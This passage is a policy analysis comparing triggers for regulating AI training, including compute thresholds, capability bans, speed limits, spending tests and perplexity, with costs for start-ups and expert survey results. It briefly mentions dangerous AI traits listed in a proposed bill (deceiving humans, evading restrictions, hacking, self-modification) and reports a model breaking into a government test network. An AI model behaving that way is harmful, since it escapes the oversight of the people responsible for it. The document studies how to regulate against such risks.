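The start-up could manage the report, but the licence would nearly double the project's cost, and the company could still be refused after paying for the training. Under MIRI's draft, the company would need approval only once, before training.

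For a large company, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $21 million at these prices, so the same $150,000 licence would add only 0.7%. The claim that a low line favours large companies is therefore convincing for licences but weak for reports. A government could reduce the problem by paying for small developers' audits. The Center's first act had fee exemptions for research and open-source developers, but most of the cost in this example comes from delay, audits and paperwork.

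Epoch AI's count of models above 10^23 FLOP has grown by roughly 200 a year. At $150,000 each, 200 licences would cost about $30 million a year, only 6% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Unreleased runs would raise the total, but the greater loss would probably come from projects that developers abandoned or never proposed.

The cost of a ban depends on what the start-up could do instead. Suppose it expects to earn $1 million from the new model, for a profit of about $792,000. If it could instead fine-tune an existing model with just under 10^22 FLOP and earn $700,000, its profit would be about $679,000. The ban would cost it $113,000, which is less than the licence would cost. The start-up would fine-tune even if it could get a licence, so a slow and expensive licence would have the same effect as a ban. If no existing model were good enough, as might happen with a new kind of scientific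 model, the ban would cost it the whole $792,000.

None of the main proposals sets a universal ban this low, though Bilge's treaty, with its exception for a joint laboratory, comes close.

### What governments might accept

A reader who supported the thresholds from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned in a comment that politicians would consider 10^24 FLOP far too low. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times higher and California's is a hundred times higher. The reader thought governments had chosen those numbers for political reasons rather than based on any safety analysis. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis and hoped this would help regulators choosing thresholds now.

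The warning is right about licences and bans, but governments have already accepted lower thresholds for documentation and reporting. The European Commission expects documentation from developers of general-purpose models from about 10^23 FLOP, and Biden's executive order used the same threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A reporting duty at 10^24 would therefore be a smaller change than it sounds. No government has yet banned training above a fixed amount of compute, so a ban at any threshold would be new.

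Raising the threshold would not satisfy every opponent. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center's first act an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", as Mowshowitz reports. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had ever read. Both objected to the whole act and would presumably also object to a permit system at 10^27. A higher threshold would be more likely to win over people like Mowshowitz, who support the act's structure but object to where it sets the threshold. It would also give universities, start-ups and smaller countries less reason to join the opposition.

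Chilson did object to one provision, which would let the agency treat a new version of a rule Congress had rejected as a different rule if a single threshold changed by 20%. The agency could, for example, replace a rejected line at 10^24 FLOP with one at 8 × 10^23. Mowshowitz agreed and wanted the provision removed. A drafter who needs votes for a low line should leave it out, since legislators will be reluctant to approve a number if they can't effectively reject the next one.

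The reader who commented on MIRI's thresholds also saw some hope in regulators repeatedly revising their rules, because people might conclude that the regulators don't know what they are doing and demand a strict halt in the meantime. So far, doubts about the numbers have mostly led to looser rules. The European Commission and the Center for AI Policy both ended up with higher thresholds than they first proposed. Support for strict measures has grown in some places, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. But even politicians who want a ban on superintelligence still have to justify requiring a licence for a start-up's medical model.

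## Comparing a low line with other triggers

A legislator who can't justify licensing a start-up's medical model might look for a trigger that singles out dangerous models more directly. It could depend on what a model can do, how fast it runs, how much the developer spends, or how well the model predicts text. To replace a low compute threshold, the trigger would have to take effect before a dangerous model exists, keep working as training methods improve, and let outsiders check whether a developer has met it.

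In late 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). On average, the experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), which in this survey meant updating them often. They supported checking models before deployment (1.46) much more than before training (0.46).

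| Trigger | Acts before a dangerous model exists? | Survives algorithmic progress? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 10^24 FLOP | Yes, if danger begins higher | Only if someone keeps lowering it | Yes for large clusters, poorly for small ones |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only if early signs come well before the danger | Yes | Only with access to the model and good tests |
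| Computing speed | No, but it limits how the model runs | Only if someone keeps lowering it | Yes for large clusters |
| Spending on training | Yes | No, and cheaper chips loosen it further | Through accounts |
| Company revenue | Yes, for large companies | Yes, for large companies | Through accounts |
| Perplexity | Partly, during training | Partly | Only with access to the model |

### A ban on dangerous capabilities

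The most ambitious capability trigger is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had first proposed a lower bar in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

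A ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, because no one would violate it until they had built a superintelligence. The bill therefore also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any one of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; deceiving humans; and modifying its own functions.

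The bill also relies on compute. It would pause the development of advanced AI systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, Stan reports. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

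This amounts to a temporary ban at the EU's threshold, followed by a licensing requirement. DeepSeek-V3 used too little compute to fall under either, though the ban on precursor traits might still cover it. The temporary ban would also weaken if the department took a long time to set up. If training efficiency grows 3× a year, then after two years a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could match one that takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency grows 10× a year, it could match one that takes about 10^27 FLOP.

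In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw models people already use. When the sponsors announced it, they said today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Both traits are on the list. Whether current models "greatly" accelerate research is debatable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. But the bill covers a system that automates research even if it accelerates that research only modestly.

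Schlangen seems right about the bill's text. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British government's hardened test network without human help, and that behavior is hard to distinguish from the bill's hacking trait. The ban on possession could also apply to anyone who keeps a downloaded model, since even a weak model can deceive somebody. The bill is stricter here than MIRI's draft agreement, which leaves existing models in use.

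The sponsors may not consider this a flaw. Sanders argues that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, and that the bill would not pause all AI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. But if the sponsors want to withdraw today's leading models, they should say so, because many people who oppose a future superintelligence don't expect to lose the software they use at work.

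Schlangen also criticises the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, for covering reckless violations as well as intentional ones. There is a good reason to cover recklessness, since a company could otherwise protect itself by not testing its models. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, so a careful developer could still end up holding an illegal model.

A ban on precursor traits leaves time to act only if those traits appear well before the danger does. There would be time if models could automate AI research long before they could escape human control, but not if one training run produced both abilities. But a capability ban is more robust to algorithmic progress than any compute limit, because a model with a forbidden trait is illegal whether its training took 10^23 FLOP or 10^27.

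Some people who want stricter regulation also think the Sanders-Casar bill goes too far. Marcus (2026) wrote *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* before the bill's text was public. Marcus wanted an AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, but opposed a permanent, unilateral ban. The plan included a push for international agreements (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but the domestic ban wouldn't wait for them. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

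The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better ones, and hopes some Republicans will support it. Representative Ro Khanna has planned legislation to temporarily ban recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

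Supporters of a low line have reason to welcome a ban on recursive self-improvement, because it would slow the algorithmic progress that makes their threshold less effective. But inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from an engineer's ordinary use of AI to write code, and S.5493 mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

### Limits on computing speed

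Aguirre would add a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to his cap of 10^27 FLOP on total compute. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines the relevant speed as the compute used to produce a model's next output, divided by the time since the previous one. For a model running steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on, so the limit equals the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models that run at more than 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s.

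Unlike a training threshold, a speed limit restricts models that already exist, so it would still apply if longer thinking made a finished model dangerous. Aguirre once assumed that a human brain performs 10^16 operations per second. On that assumption, his limit allows a single system as many operations per second as 10,000 brains. Regulators would have to decide when thousands of copies working together count as one system.

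A limit on cluster speed can't replace a training-compute threshold as low as 10^24 FLOP. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s passes 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours. To keep a four-month training run to about 10^24 FLOP, the speed limit would have to be 10^17 FLOP/s, the peak speed of a hundred H100s, and a developer could still pass 10^24 FLOP by training for longer.

Speed is easier to check than total compute because inspectors can measure the hardware directly, without reconstructing its past use. Aguirre proposes using security features in the chips. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would also receive data on how the cluster is used. Each chip could be set to connect only to approved chips, which would cap the size of a cluster. Companies would begin by reporting quarterly estimates of their compute and eventually attach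 cryptographic proof to each output.

Keep the Future Human says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and expect that controls a state couldn't tamper with would take two to five years to develop. Aguirre concedes that as chips get faster, his limits will apply to smaller clusters and perhaps to individual chips, and that better algorithms may require lower limits. A speed limit therefore becomes outdated in much the same way as a limit on total compute.

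### Spending and company size

Budgets and revenues appear in company accounts, so auditors can check them without understanding AI. California and New York already use a revenue test, and the Center for AI Policy's second act uses a spending test of $1 billion. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office also lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as separate defined terms.

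A spending threshold takes effect before training, but it loosens faster than a compute threshold. If compute per dollar keeps growing 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much effective compute every year. After three years, a developer could stay under a $1 billion threshold and train a model that would cost about $89 billion today. To stay equally strict, the threshold would have to fall to about $224 million after one year, $50 million after two and $11 million after three.

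A low threshold could also be set on spending. At the rental prices used for the start-up's medical model, 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million, so a ban on training runs above $2 million would initially be about as strict as MIRI's. It would give small companies no more relief than a compute threshold does, and companies that own their chips could dispute how much of the purchase price counts toward each run.

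A revenue threshold spares small companies and keeps covering large ones however efficient their methods become. But a company can train a capable model before it earns much. DeepSeek-V3's final training run would cost about $7 million at the same rental prices, which many investors could provide to a company with no revenue. A revenue test is therefore a reasonable way to decide who has to write reports, but it is poorly suited to deciding who may train a dangerous model.

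### The laboratories' proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for the leading laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

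The power to block training would take effect before a dangerous model exists if officials could recognise a risky run in advance, but they would face the same uncertainty that led MIRI to choose a low compute limit. The wait between models would remain effective as algorithms improve, because it depends on how much stronger the new model is and not on a fixed number. It would slow development without capping it. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait after each would stretch four generations from two years to three at most, since human researchers could keep working during the waits.

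Outsiders can't see when a company begins using a model in its own research, so evaluators inside the companies are essential. This arrangement suits a few large laboratories that operate openly, but it would do nothing about a hidden cluster or a foreign competitor.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This is the exponential of the loss that scaling laws predict:

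perplexity = e^L

Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next tokens, so a lower number means a better model. Under the DeepMind formula, perplexity falls from 6.8 at 10^24 FLOP to 6.4 at 10^25 and 6.1 at 10^26. A rule that required safeguards below 6.4 would start out equivalent to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would also cover a developer who used better data to reach 6.4 with a tenth of the compute, which that compute threshold would miss.

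Perplexity has another advantage over capability tests. Developers can forecast it from small training runs and measure it at every checkpoint, so they could stop training before reaching the limit.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Better text prediction probably doesn't explain the gains OpenAI got from training o1 to reason, which supports his first and last points. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could keep improving its model with the same kind of training.

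A company could game the perplexity measure by slightly flattening the model's probabilities, so that the model seemed less certain but still ranked the same token first. Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If its tokens were 10% longer and the model predicted the text equally well, a perplexity of 6.4 would become about 7.7, which is what we would expect from a model trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve the token problem, but detecting flattened probabilities would require inspectors to examine the model itself. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers perplexity by only about 5% or 6%, so a small error in perplexity would produce a large error in estimated compute.

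### Why the experts were divided on compute

The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed rated capability thresholds much higher than compute thresholds. Capability thresholds scored 1.13, while the statement that some thresholds should depend on training compute scored 0.28 and divided the experts more than any other statement. Red lines, defined in the survey as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, scored 1.01.

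The experts agreed more strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk (1.20) than that compute should be used to select models for further scrutiny (0.68). A ban at 10^24 FLOP uses compute alone to make that determination. On using compute to select models for scrutiny, respondents from companies averaged −0.17, while the others averaged 0.79.

These results count against a low ban more than against a low reporting threshold. They don't show that capability thresholds would work, because the same experts gave 1.21 to the statement that the limits of current tests make such thresholds hard to set and evaluate. The experts gave only 0.50 to using capability thresholds to pause development, though they gave red lines 0.93. The survey predates nearly all the models and bills discussed here, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked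 whether thresholds are appropriate at all.

In a separate public consultation, 26 of 45 participants thought compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, three considered them sufficient on their own, and four strongly opposed them. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly recommends using compute as an initial filter and capability tests as a complement.

### Combinations that advocates accept and reject

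Supporters of a low line can accept other triggers, but they care whether a model has to meet one trigger or all of them before a rule applies. Suppose a compute threshold and a capability test each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that requires either trigger misses 4% of dangerous models and catches 19% of harmless ones. A rule that requires both misses 36% and catches 1%. Someone who fears extinction will prefer the first rule, and someone who worries mainly about small developers will prefer the second.

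The low-line proposals mostly follow the first pattern. PauseAI's ban applies to a model that exceeds any one of its limits on parameters, compute or test scores. Scher and colleagues combine compute limits with chip tracking and restrictions on research, and would let inspectors pause a permitted run if the model showed worrying capabilities. S.5493 also fits the pattern because it pauses systems above 10^25 FLOP and bans precursor traits in systems of any size. A supporter of a low line could accept the structure of S.5493 but ask for a lower compute threshold.

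Aguirre's tiers, which sort models by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, could be adapted in the same way. A developer would have to register a model strong in two of these before training it, and would need an approved safety plan for one strong in all three. Models above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s would be illegal whatever their traits. Lowering the 10^27 FLOP cap to 10^24 would create a low line, with capability rules for models below it. Developers would still have to predict a model's traits before training it.

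A supporter of a low line would have to reject another part of Aguirre's plan, which would exempt models from strict liability if they stay below a compute threshold no more than a tenth of his caps. That threshold could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's recent frontier models might qualify on training compute. The revenue tests in California and New York raise a similar problem, because a small company can exceed 10^26 FLOP and still not be covered by the rules.

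The sharpest disagreement is over whether a developer may train above the line if the model later passes its tests. Heim and Koessler recommend allowing this, and OpenAI's proposal would let laboratories exceed each limit once they had shown adequate safeguards. MIRI would accept tests as an additional reason to stop a run, but not as permission to exceed 10^24 FLOP. Many advocates would welcome Amodei's waiting period as a first step, but Yudkowsky considered even a six-month pause far too short.
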